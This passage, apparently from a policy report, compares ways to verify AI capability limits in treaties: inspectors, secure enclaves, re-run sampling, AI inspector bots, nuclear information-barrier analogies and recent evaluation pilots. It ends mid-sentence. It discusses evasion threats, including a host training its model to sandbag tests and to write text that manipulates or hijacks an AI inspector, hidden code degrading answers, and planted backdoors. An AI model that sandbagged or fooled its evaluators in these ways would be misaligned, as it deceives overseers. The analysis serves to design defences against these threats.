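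According to Harack and colleagues, construction could plausibly start at once, but the remaining security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Cutting the site off completely is also a problem, because the equipment monitoring the building needs some way to report what it detects. Several of their schemes depend on a neutral data centre, and they call developing one, or discovering that it is infeasible, a major crux for AI verification.

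### Inspectors in the host's data centre

The quickest arrangement is for B to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart rate this option High, at less than a year, because it needs no new technology.

B's inspectors arrive with the 500 tasks on a drive. A's engineers show them the weights file, compute its hash in front of them and start the model on A's machines. The inspectors read the code that runs the model, enter the tasks and see every answer. If an answer looks suspiciously weak, they can reword the prompt, give the model a tool or let it reason for longer. They leave with a score. A can wipe its machines afterwards, but the inspectors will remember what they saw of A's code. B has to assume that A recorded the tasks, so it needs 500 new ones for the next visit.

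The main technical advantage is that inspectors can improvise. Some elicitation needs deep access to the model, which is hard to arrange in an enclave. For these cases, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors work inside a neutral facility, which combines a visit with a neutral site.

In A's own data centre, the inspectors have little protection against a substituted model, because the hash they see comes from A's computer. They could bring their own computer, but then A would have to load its weights onto B's machine. Scher and Thiergart present using inspectors as an improvement on relying on A's own reports, but warn that it may be hard to give inspectors enough access without creating security risks.

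*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections among the methods that work only if a state grants access. Harack and colleagues think states could set up human checks fairly quickly, either as an extra safeguard or while better tools are under development, but they would not have an agreement rely mainly on them. They also doubt that a person looking through a terabyte of weights would notice anything that software had missed.

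### Re-running a sample of the host's own tests

A could also run the tests itself and let B audit the results. For each task, A records the prompt, the settings and the model's full answer. It sends B the model's total score and a hash of every record, so that B can detect any later change to the records. B then picks some tasks at random. A supplies those records and the weights to a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks the records against the hashes, runs the model again on the same prompts, tells B whether the answers match and erases its copies.

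A small sample is enough to catch a large lie. Suppose A's model really solves 130 tasks, and A reports 100 to stay within the limit. It has to turn 30 successes into failures, so 6% of its 500 records are false. Cankaya gives the standard formula for the chance that at least one of $n$ random checks finds a false record when a share $p$ of the records is false:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.06$, 50 checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing A, and 100 checks would almost certainly expose A. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number of records. If only 1% were false, B would need about 300 checks for the same 95% chance, even if there were millions of records.

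For this to work, an honest re-run has to give the same answer as the original, but AI models do not always repeat their answers exactly. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can vary with how they divide the work. The resulting tiny difference may change one word of an answer and, with it, the rest of the text.

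Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if A avoids operations whose order can vary randomly and logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together at each step. The re-run can then imitate the original arithmetic, even on different hardware.

Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running as a way to confirm reported tests but don't rate that use separately. They rate re-running training and other work on AI chips as Medium, at one to five years. This arrangement saves a lot of computation but still needs a trusted place for the re-run. Baker and colleagues say that building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure is one of the field's open challenges.

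It also has a serious flaw as a check on a capability limit, because A has to know the tasks to run them and so can train the model to fail them beforehand. Every record would then be true and every re-run would match, so B would confirm a score far below what the model could do.

If A sells public access to its model, B could skip the records and send its own tasks as an ordinary customer. Scher and Thiergart think this would rarely help with a treaty, because a state might use its best models only internally.

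### An AI system as the inspector

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system, which they call an evaluations bot, might be able to adapt to what the model does, as a human inspector can, and have its memory erased afterwards. Human inspectors cannot forget what they see, and enclave programs, which can erase their memory, usually follow a fixed script.

A and B would build the system together, so that each could check that the other had not planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the system behaves. They would install it in a neutral facility. A would bring the weights, B would bring the tasks, and the facility would compare the weights with the commitments from A's data centre. The system could then spend days trying different prompts and tools or training A's model further, with access that A would never give a foreign engineer. It would report only a pass or a fail. The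 facility would then wipe the weights, the tasks and the system's records.

Scher and Thiergart rate this as Medium, at one to six years. AI systems have since become much better at long technical tasks, so competence is probably less of an obstacle now than trust. Scher and Thiergart warned that a model capable enough for such work might not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist manipulation better than 2024 models did. The testing system must read whatever A's model writes, so A could train its model to write text that misleads the testing system or takes control of it. Cankaya lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the open problems for AI inspectors.

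Cankaya cites an early version of such an inspector, an AI auditor that reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Testing a frontier model is harder. An inspector that can show the full capabilities of A's model may need to be nearly as capable itself, so two states that had agreed to limit such models might have to build one together.

### The five arrangements side by side

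| Arrangement | Where the test runs | Who can see B's tasks | What B receives | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | A's data centre | Nobody but B | A result | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Neutral facility | A jointly guarded site | Nobody but B, unless people assess the case | A result | Medium, 1–6 years |
| Visiting inspectors | A's data centre | Probably A | All that the inspectors see | High, under 1 year |
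| Re-run sample | A's data centre, then a trusted computer | A | A's score, and whether the sample matches | Medium, 1–5 years for chip work in general |
| AI inspector | A jointly guarded site | The AI system | A result | Medium, 1–6 years |

The entries for the enclave, the neutral facility and the AI inspector assume the hardware works as intended. Only visits could begin within a year, but they expose more of both sides' secrets than those three do.

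A High rating doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. Scher and Thiergart also give a High rating, at less than a year, to a system in which A just reports its own score, though they say this provides very little confidence.

### Whether existing chips are good enough

Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful about present hardware. Some leading AI chips already have enclave functions, so they think rollout could be rapid. Under their plan, both sides would also inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously with cameras and other sensors to make physical attacks hard to hide. Even so, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

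Baker and colleagues agree that the enclave functions are useful but warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips. They want engineers to develop open, heavily tested security designs and chipmakers to build them into leading products. Until research makes substantial progress, they expect a determined state could get around technical checks inside the chips or attached to them.

They would therefore combine six kinds of evidence. Three are technical: the chips' own security features, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A full version of any one should be able to verify compliance, so A would have to defeat all six. The human sources could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. A whistleblower could report something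 no enclave would detect, such as an order to make the model fail.

The disagreement is partly about what guards can achieve. If guards and sensors stop A from touching the hardware, the chips have to withstand only attacks through software. But guards do not help if someone tampered with a chip before it arrived. Harack and colleagues concede that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In a treaty between the United States and China, a test on NVIDIA hardware would require China to trust chips that an American company designed.

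One response is to put the security in a simpler device, a small secure processor beside each AI chip. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed this in 2024 under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with. In the example, it could confirm during normal use that A's chips still hold the weights that B tested. The processor is programmable, so A and B could change the rules later without new hardware.

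Estimates of how long such devices would take to develop differ widely. Scher and Thiergart give two to five years for the main design, although they think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, because they can be simple enough for both sides to inspect and don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. The estimates differ partly because a network device that only hashes traffic is much easier to build than a sealed processor that controls a chip.

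### Three computers instead of one trusted chip

Cankaya thinks the field should largely stop trying to build an advanced chip that two rival states can both trust. Enclaves depend on their manufacturers, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a vendor to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone its own. Inspecting the chips would not resolve this, because researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and that such sabotage is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

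In Cankaya's design, each side needs to trust only its own computer. A sealed room in A's data centre holds at least three of them. A trusts the first, B trusts the second, and a third party trusts the last. They come from separate suppliers and have as little software in common as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. A capability test in such a room would go as follows:

1. A's weights and B's tasks enter the room as light in optical fibres. Glass splitters copy the light, so all three computers receive the same data.
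2. Each computer hashes the weights, checks the hash against A's declaration, runs the 500 tasks and calculates the result.
3. The computers compare their results. If all three agree, the room releases the result to both sides.
4. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the two states start an investigation under rules they have already agreed.

B can trust a "pass" because its own computer also produced that result. Letting B's computer into the data centre is acceptable to A because nothing gets out unless A's computer has produced exactly the same output. The parts that both sides must be able to inspect are simple optical ones. A basic splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together. It has no circuits that could hide anything, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

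B's computer could still hide a message in the timing or flicker of its light. To prevent this, A's equipment converts the outgoing signal to electricity and back into new light, and sends it at a different time. Another splitter returns a copy to B's computer, which checks that A has not changed the content.

A trillion-weight model needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. When the room repeats work that A has already recorded, each side's small trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds A's recorded answer, so the chip cannot fake a match. A new test has no recorded answer to withhold, so it relies on comparing the three results for protection.

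B's computer can still leak one bit to B by giving a wrong result on purpose, because this stops the release and the interruption can act as a signal. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

Cankaya and Harack's group also differ on where the test should take place. Cankaya leans towards a room in the host's own data centre, because then the weights do not leave the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya acknowledges that a few shared sites would be easier to protect than a room in every data centre, if the two sides could agree on a safe way to move the data.

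The aim is a system that states could install within weeks or months, built mostly from parts already on sale, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet tested the whole design. Cankaya published it to invite corrections and lists basic open questions, including how to install the room's equipment and supply its power securely.

The design is mainly meant to check what work A has done on its chips, and its strictest protections are for A's secrets. A capability test would also put B's secrets at risk. A's computer in the sealed room has to hold all 500 tasks to run them, and the room is in A's building. B would rely on the seals, the guards and a complete memory wipe to keep A's staff from recovering the tasks.

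## What nuclear inspections show about measuring a secret object

Since the 1990s, nuclear inspectors have worked on a problem much like State B's. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear weapon without learning how the weapon is built. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to see, but a treaty covering stored warheads or their dismantling would have to address it. The inspected state also has a legal duty to keep the design secret, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

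### How an information barrier works

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons. The energies of the gamma rays reveal which isotopes (variants of the element) are present, and the neutrons help show how much plutonium there is. In the late 1990s, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, considered every measurement method they could think of. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) says they concluded that each one could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

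They therefore kept the usual detectors but hid the data behind an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how their design works:

1. The host's staff put the sealed container into a shielded enclosure with a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector, and close the door.
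2. Simple computers work out the mass and isotopes of the plutonium. They have no hard drives, and they keep secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
3. The computers compare each figure with an agreed threshold.
4. Indicators outside the enclosure show a yes or a no for each property.
5. If anyone opens the enclosure during a measurement, a separate device cuts the power and the data disappear.

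A secure enclave is the counterpart of this equipment in the proposals for AI tests.

### Attributes and templates

The attribute method checks an object against agreed thresholds. The design above checks that the container holds plutonium, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons material), and that the mass is above an agreed value. The template method compares the object with a reference item that the inspectors already believe is genuine. The equipment takes a detailed radiation fingerprint of each and shows only whether they match.

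Checking a capability limit resembles an attribute check, because B wants to know whether A's model solves more or fewer than 100 tasks. A hash check resembles a template check, because it compares the file under test with one that A has declared. The hash check is stricter, because a nuclear template has to allow for slight differences between warheads of the same type.

Both methods have weaknesses that also apply to AI. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. If the threshold is 2 kg, a host could remove 1.4 kg from a 3.5 kg component and still get a green light. State A could likewise tune its model to solve 99 tasks.

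Templates require a reference item that inspectors can trust, which is difficult to find. Under one proposal, inspectors would arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random, since a state is unlikely to arm its working missiles with fakes. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their plan to take the first hash while A's model is in normal use.

### The Trilateral Initiative

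The United States, Russia and the IAEA began this joint effort in 1996. They wanted to bring plutonium from dismantled warheads under inspection before it was converted into a form that held no secrets, because the conversion could take decades.

American laboratories built two prototypes and showed the first at Los Alamos in June 1999. The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see diagnostic information, and the causes took a long time to find. Langner and colleagues suggested that only the host might be allowed to read error codes.

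Russia's federal nuclear centre in Sarov then built a complete system, the AVNG, with American money. It ran the system for a joint audience over three days in June 2009, with the mass threshold at 2 kg. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that every measurement produced the correct lights. For the three plutonium sources they describe measuring, those were:

| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
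|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

These were easy cases. The laboratory had a fourth source that was right on both thresholds, with a mass of 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10, but Kondratov and colleagues do not describe a measurement of it. A model built to the edge of a treaty limit would be in a similar position.

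None of the sources was secret either. Each was in a container with grooves that marked its contents as unclassified. To simulate a secret item, the staff filled in the grooves on one container and measured it again with only the lights showing.

The American observers sat in a conference room in an open area and never entered the room where the work was done. They followed the work by telephone and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to smile and wave. Each morning they also handed over something the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.

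By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), new administrations in both countries ended it in 2002 and declared it a success. They left each state to negotiate an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place.

### Why both sides found it hard to trust the same equipment

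The host needs to know that the equipment cannot leak secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspector needs to know that the green light reflects what is in the container, which they call authentication. Each side would like to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because whoever goes last could tamper with it. An inspector could add a hidden recorder, and a host could wire the light to turn green every time.

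Under the Trilateral Initiative, each system had to be manufactured in the country that would use it, which helped the host but made the inspectors' work harder. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side, called authentication the project's most challenging task.

Inspectors normally test an instrument on a sample they have checked themselves. Here they could check only unclassified samples, which might be very different from the secret ones. The AVNG's designers therefore gave it an open mode as well as the secure mode with its lights. In the open mode, inspectors measuring non-secret plutonium could see the full data.

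Good results in open mode are reassuring only if the equipment works the same way in secure mode. To ensure this, the designers used a control computer to register whether the item was secret and a separate computer to measure it. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measurement could not depend on whether the item was secret. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues also cite the joint design work, the simple modular parts and the observers' freedom to choose which source came next as reasons for confidence. They conclude that such measures increase confidence but generally cannot make it absolute.

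### The United Kingdom–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tested whether a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could help verify disarmament. They swapped roles for exercises held in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb, and Britons played the inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

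The two countries had jointly designed a battery-powered information barrier made from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before use, then take the removed one away to examine. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the barrier correctly confirmed the material all four times the inspectors used it. At the end, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

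That confidence depended partly on a simulated step, because the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility and the inspectors only acted out authenticating it. The host was also short of staff, and at times inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

The exercise also exposed a more basic gap, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialisation problem". The barrier confirmed that each container held the declared material, and seals helped the inspectors follow the object from one stage to the next, but nothing showed that the object presented at the start was the declared type of bomb. An AI treaty would have the same problem. Inspectors could use a hash to check that the file being tested is the one A declared, but not that A declared the right file.

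In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, Norway played the inspectors and the hosts were told to put security first. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building. The hosts would not discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone might fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the information barrier could by then recognise weapons-grade plutonium, but only in the laboratory.

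Britain and the United States have gone further and measured real warheads together. They could do so because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange nuclear weapons secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) explains that the information would therefore stay protected even if an experimental technique failed. The most realistic tests have thus involved two allies that could tolerate a leak to each other.

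Even these allies quarrelled over who should authenticate the equipment. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a summary of an exercise in 2010 and 2011, reports that the monitoring team assumed authentication was its responsibility alone. The host team wanted an equal say, because a mishandled check could make an honest host appear to be cheating. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling, and the hosts took the monitors' refusals as a sign of bad faith. In 2020, Chambers's *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics* still listed trust in another party's equipment among the key challenges.

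### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads so that an inspection would produce no secret measurement to hide.

An example with marbles illustrates the method. Suppose a host has two bags of 30 marbles and wants to prove that they match without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair hold the same large number of marbles, chosen at random for each pair. The inspector picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the inspector now counts 4,812 marbles in both, the bags almost certainly match. The number 30 stays secret because the inspector never learned how many marbles those last two buckets held before.

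In a warhead inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes a bank of detectors. An ordinary image would reveal the design, so the host privately preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. Suppose the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 500 counts at one position. The host preloads 700 counts there, so that this position totals 1,200, like every other, and the inspector sees a uniform image that doesn't reveal the design. If a fake adds 650 counts there instead of 500, the inspector sees a total of 1,350 rather than 1,200.

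A host could try to prepare a second negative that fits the fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use for the reference warhead and which for the item under test. A host that cheats this way has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round but only about a 3% chance over five. A failed attempt may also expose part of the design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

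The version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* rested on calculations. Two later experiments tried related methods on physical objects:

- Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used blocks of aluminium and steel, and detectors without electronics in which neutrons produce countable bubbles. A matching arrangement gave a flat result. The system clearly detected a rearranged pattern and an added or missing steel block. When an aluminium block replaced a steel one, the evidence was weaker, with a difference that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time.
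- Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, wanted a method that could better distinguish isotopes. They used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, and detected the wrong mixture in about five minutes per object. A box built to look like the reference cylinder from the front passed the first measurement, but failed when they turned it.

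Neither experiment used plutonium, and both methods need a trusted reference warhead. The methods check whether an object matches a reference, which is already the easiest part of the AI problem because a hash can do this for files with very little computation.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A 3.5 kg plutonium source has the same mass whoever measures it, but a model's score depends on how the tester elicits its capabilities. Inspectors can check a detector against certified plutonium samples, but they cannot check a capability test the same way because nobody can certify the most a model can do.

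A host can still make plutonium harder to detect by shielding it. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors checked supposedly empty containers for both gamma rays and neutrons, which are hard to block at the same time. The properties of matter limit how well a host can hide plutonium from both checks, but no similar limit is known for sandbagging.

The AVNG tested for a minimum, confirming that a container held more than 2 kg of plutonium, so a host with too little would have had to fake the rest. A capability limit sets a maximum, so the inspector must confirm that something is absent, which is closer to checking the empty containers.

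The AVNG's two modes would be useful in an AI test, but they would prove less than they do for plutonium. A and B could first run their test program on a model with public weights and look at every answer, then run it on A's secret model and see only the result. This would show that the program scores answers correctly. But while plutonium emits the same radiation in either mode, a model processes the test questions and may answer them differently from ordinary requests.

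### What nuclear specialists advise

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

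Daley expects the same conflict to be worse in AI agreements. More assurance may expose strategic secrets, but protecting them leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Daley's main example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which gives each side warning but sets no limit on capability. The conflict would probably be sharper under a capability limit, because inspectors would need to test the model as well as check records of chip use.

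*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with each other, and would include checking a limit on A's and B's models. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they urge specialists to do the technical work before a political opening appears. The Trilateral Initiative largely supports their view, because its equipment worked but the negotiations never happened. However, the dispute between Britain and the United States shows that political goodwill does not settle who gets to check the equipment.

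Safeguards may still help find models that a state has not declared. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail. It rates the feasibility of a database of public information as high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware get a low rating, because they need an international body with the power to demand them.

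None of the three shows what a model can do. They are useful when combined, as when the IAEA compares a state's reports with its own inspections and outside information. B could compare A's list of chips with shipping records and satellite images of A's data centres, and ask about any chips that A had left out.

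## What pilots and current outside testing have demonstrated

Engineers have built and run several parts of the tests that the design studies describe, but no state has used them on a rival's secret model. The pilots involved companies, nonprofits and government institutes that had chosen to cooperate. They provide good evidence on whether the software works and what it costs, but much weaker evidence on how well it would withstand a host determined to cheat.

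### Rehearsals with public models

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran an early pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither side risked a secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, explain that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an NVIDIA H100 chip with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud. The test had four steps:

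1. Each side put its file on its own server, next to a made-up file in the same format that the other side could open.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up files.
3. Both sides read the program, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the run.
4. The real files travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. It ran the model, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

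The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the program. The test used only five questions and a tiny model, so it is a poor guide to how long a real inspection would take. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture (the size and arrangement of its layers), which a company would want to hide.

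A team at the University of Cambridge measured costs more carefully. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. That enclave works only with ordinary processors, not AI chips, and has little memory, so they compressed each weight to 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic requests. These are the results for speed, cost and the exam:

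| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Twice as many cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| AI chip, uncompressed model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on an AI chip. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference comes from doing without an AI chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would take about three days to produce 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on an AI chip to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five.

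For a capability limit, the exam scores are more worrying than the cost. The first three runs used the same compressed model, and random variation in its word choice moved the score by up to four points. The uncompressed model scored higher than in all three runs. If a treaty set the ceiling at 55%, the compressed copy would comply but the original would exceed it. In the Cambridge design, the enclave can compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable.

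The prototype also depends on trusting Amazon. The two sides could run the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that forging a result would require breaking all of them. But each enclave would hold a copy of the secrets, so breaking any one of them would leak the secrets.

### A secret model and secret questions

In August 2026, Google allowed outsiders to test a model it keeps secret on questions that Google was not allowed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes two runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed those prompts before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's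 context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the milestone that the 2024 pilot did not reach, because both organisations now had real secrets to protect.

The model ran on a single H100 in Google's own cloud. Google's report does not give the model's size, but at one byte per weight, the chip's memory would hold at most 80 billion weights, less than a tenth of State A's model. The report puts the slowdown below 5%, but this is NVIDIA's figure for the chip, not a measurement from the pilot. As in 2024, the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

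Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI's staff read everything the model wrote, so this arrangement was less restrictive than the treaty designs, in which the enclave would release only a number or a pass.

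The pilot also had to protect trade secrets in the code that runs Gemini, whereas the treaty designs assume that both sides can read the whole test program. Without reading that code, AVERI could not rule out that it would copy AVERI's prompts out of the enclave. OpenMined's solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Such a list includes adding two arrays of numbers but not sending a message over the network. A checking tool confirms that the hidden code uses only the listed functions.

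This protects the prompts but not the score. Hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still scramble the numbers a model uses to choose its next word, so that it answers badly. Google had no reason to do that in a safety test it had volunteered for, but State A would have a reason because it wants a low score.

Google could not fully meet the condition. Rewriting Gemini to use only public functions was too large a job for the project, so some of the code stayed hidden and unchecked, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that it matches, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

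Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. That was reasonable for the pilot's purpose, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as keeping test questions out of a model's training, where they would inflate its score. But between rival states, the same arrangement would mean that State A certified its own inspection.

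NIST, the US government's standards agency, has also agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's records.

### Looking inside a large model

Google's pilot involved only sending prompts to the model and collecting its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outsiders need to examine a model's internals to uncover risks that such tests miss. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has since designed an enclave for this purpose. The auditor would get a fixed set of instruments to record the model's internal activity, push it in a chosen direction, see which parts of the model handle each piece of text, and measure how strongly each input affects the output. A controlled exit would restrict and monitor outgoing data.

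In 2026, Pour Demain tried the instruments on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, spread over eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). They work for Tinfoil, which provided the platform, so they have a commercial interest in the technology looking practical. The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the instruments attached.

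The difference comes from how the processor controls the AI chips. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate operations. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The instruments are small programs that copy out data after each layer, and a replayed recording skips them, so the software has to issue every operation individually. In an enclave, the traffic between the processor and the AI chips is encrypted, so each instruction takes longer.

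These percentages compare runs with and without the enclave when everything else is the same, which hides a larger cost. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for a second model:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Instruments attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

Attaching the instruments makes this model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. With the instruments and an enclave, it takes almost five times as long as in normal use. Some of this slowdown is avoidable, because the software could issue operations one at a time only for the layers under examination. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for an occasional inspection.

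The eight-chip run also exceeds the single-chip limit that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) still reported. By June 2026, a model three-quarters the size of State A's was running in an enclave. Larger models need many linked servers, and Trask and colleagues still list encrypted clusters of such servers as a next step. The 2024 team warned that these clusters might also leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

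Judgments of how mature the technology is depend on what it has to withstand. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes an architecture much like Pour Demain's. It rates the enclaves themselves as ready for production and the measuring instruments as a design that still needs to be built and tested. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, was more reserved in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), which considered enclaves a useful extra layer of defence but pointed to known vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications. Both assessments can be right if, as Harack thinks, enclaves are good enough for commercial models but not against a great power.

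### Proving a score without trusted hardware

Every pilot so far depends on trusting whoever made the chips. A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead. State A would run the test on its own machines and send State B a proof that the declared model got a certain score, and B could check the proof without seeing the weights.

Let $W$ be the weights, $h$ the commitment that A published when it declared the model, $x_i$ the questions and $y_i$ the correct answers. Write $M_W(x_i)$ for the answer that the model gives to question $i$. A proves that it knows some $W$ for which

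$$\text{commit}(W) = h \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{500} \mathbf{1}[M_W(x_i) = y_i] = s$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $s$ is the number of tasks solved. The proof works roughly like this:

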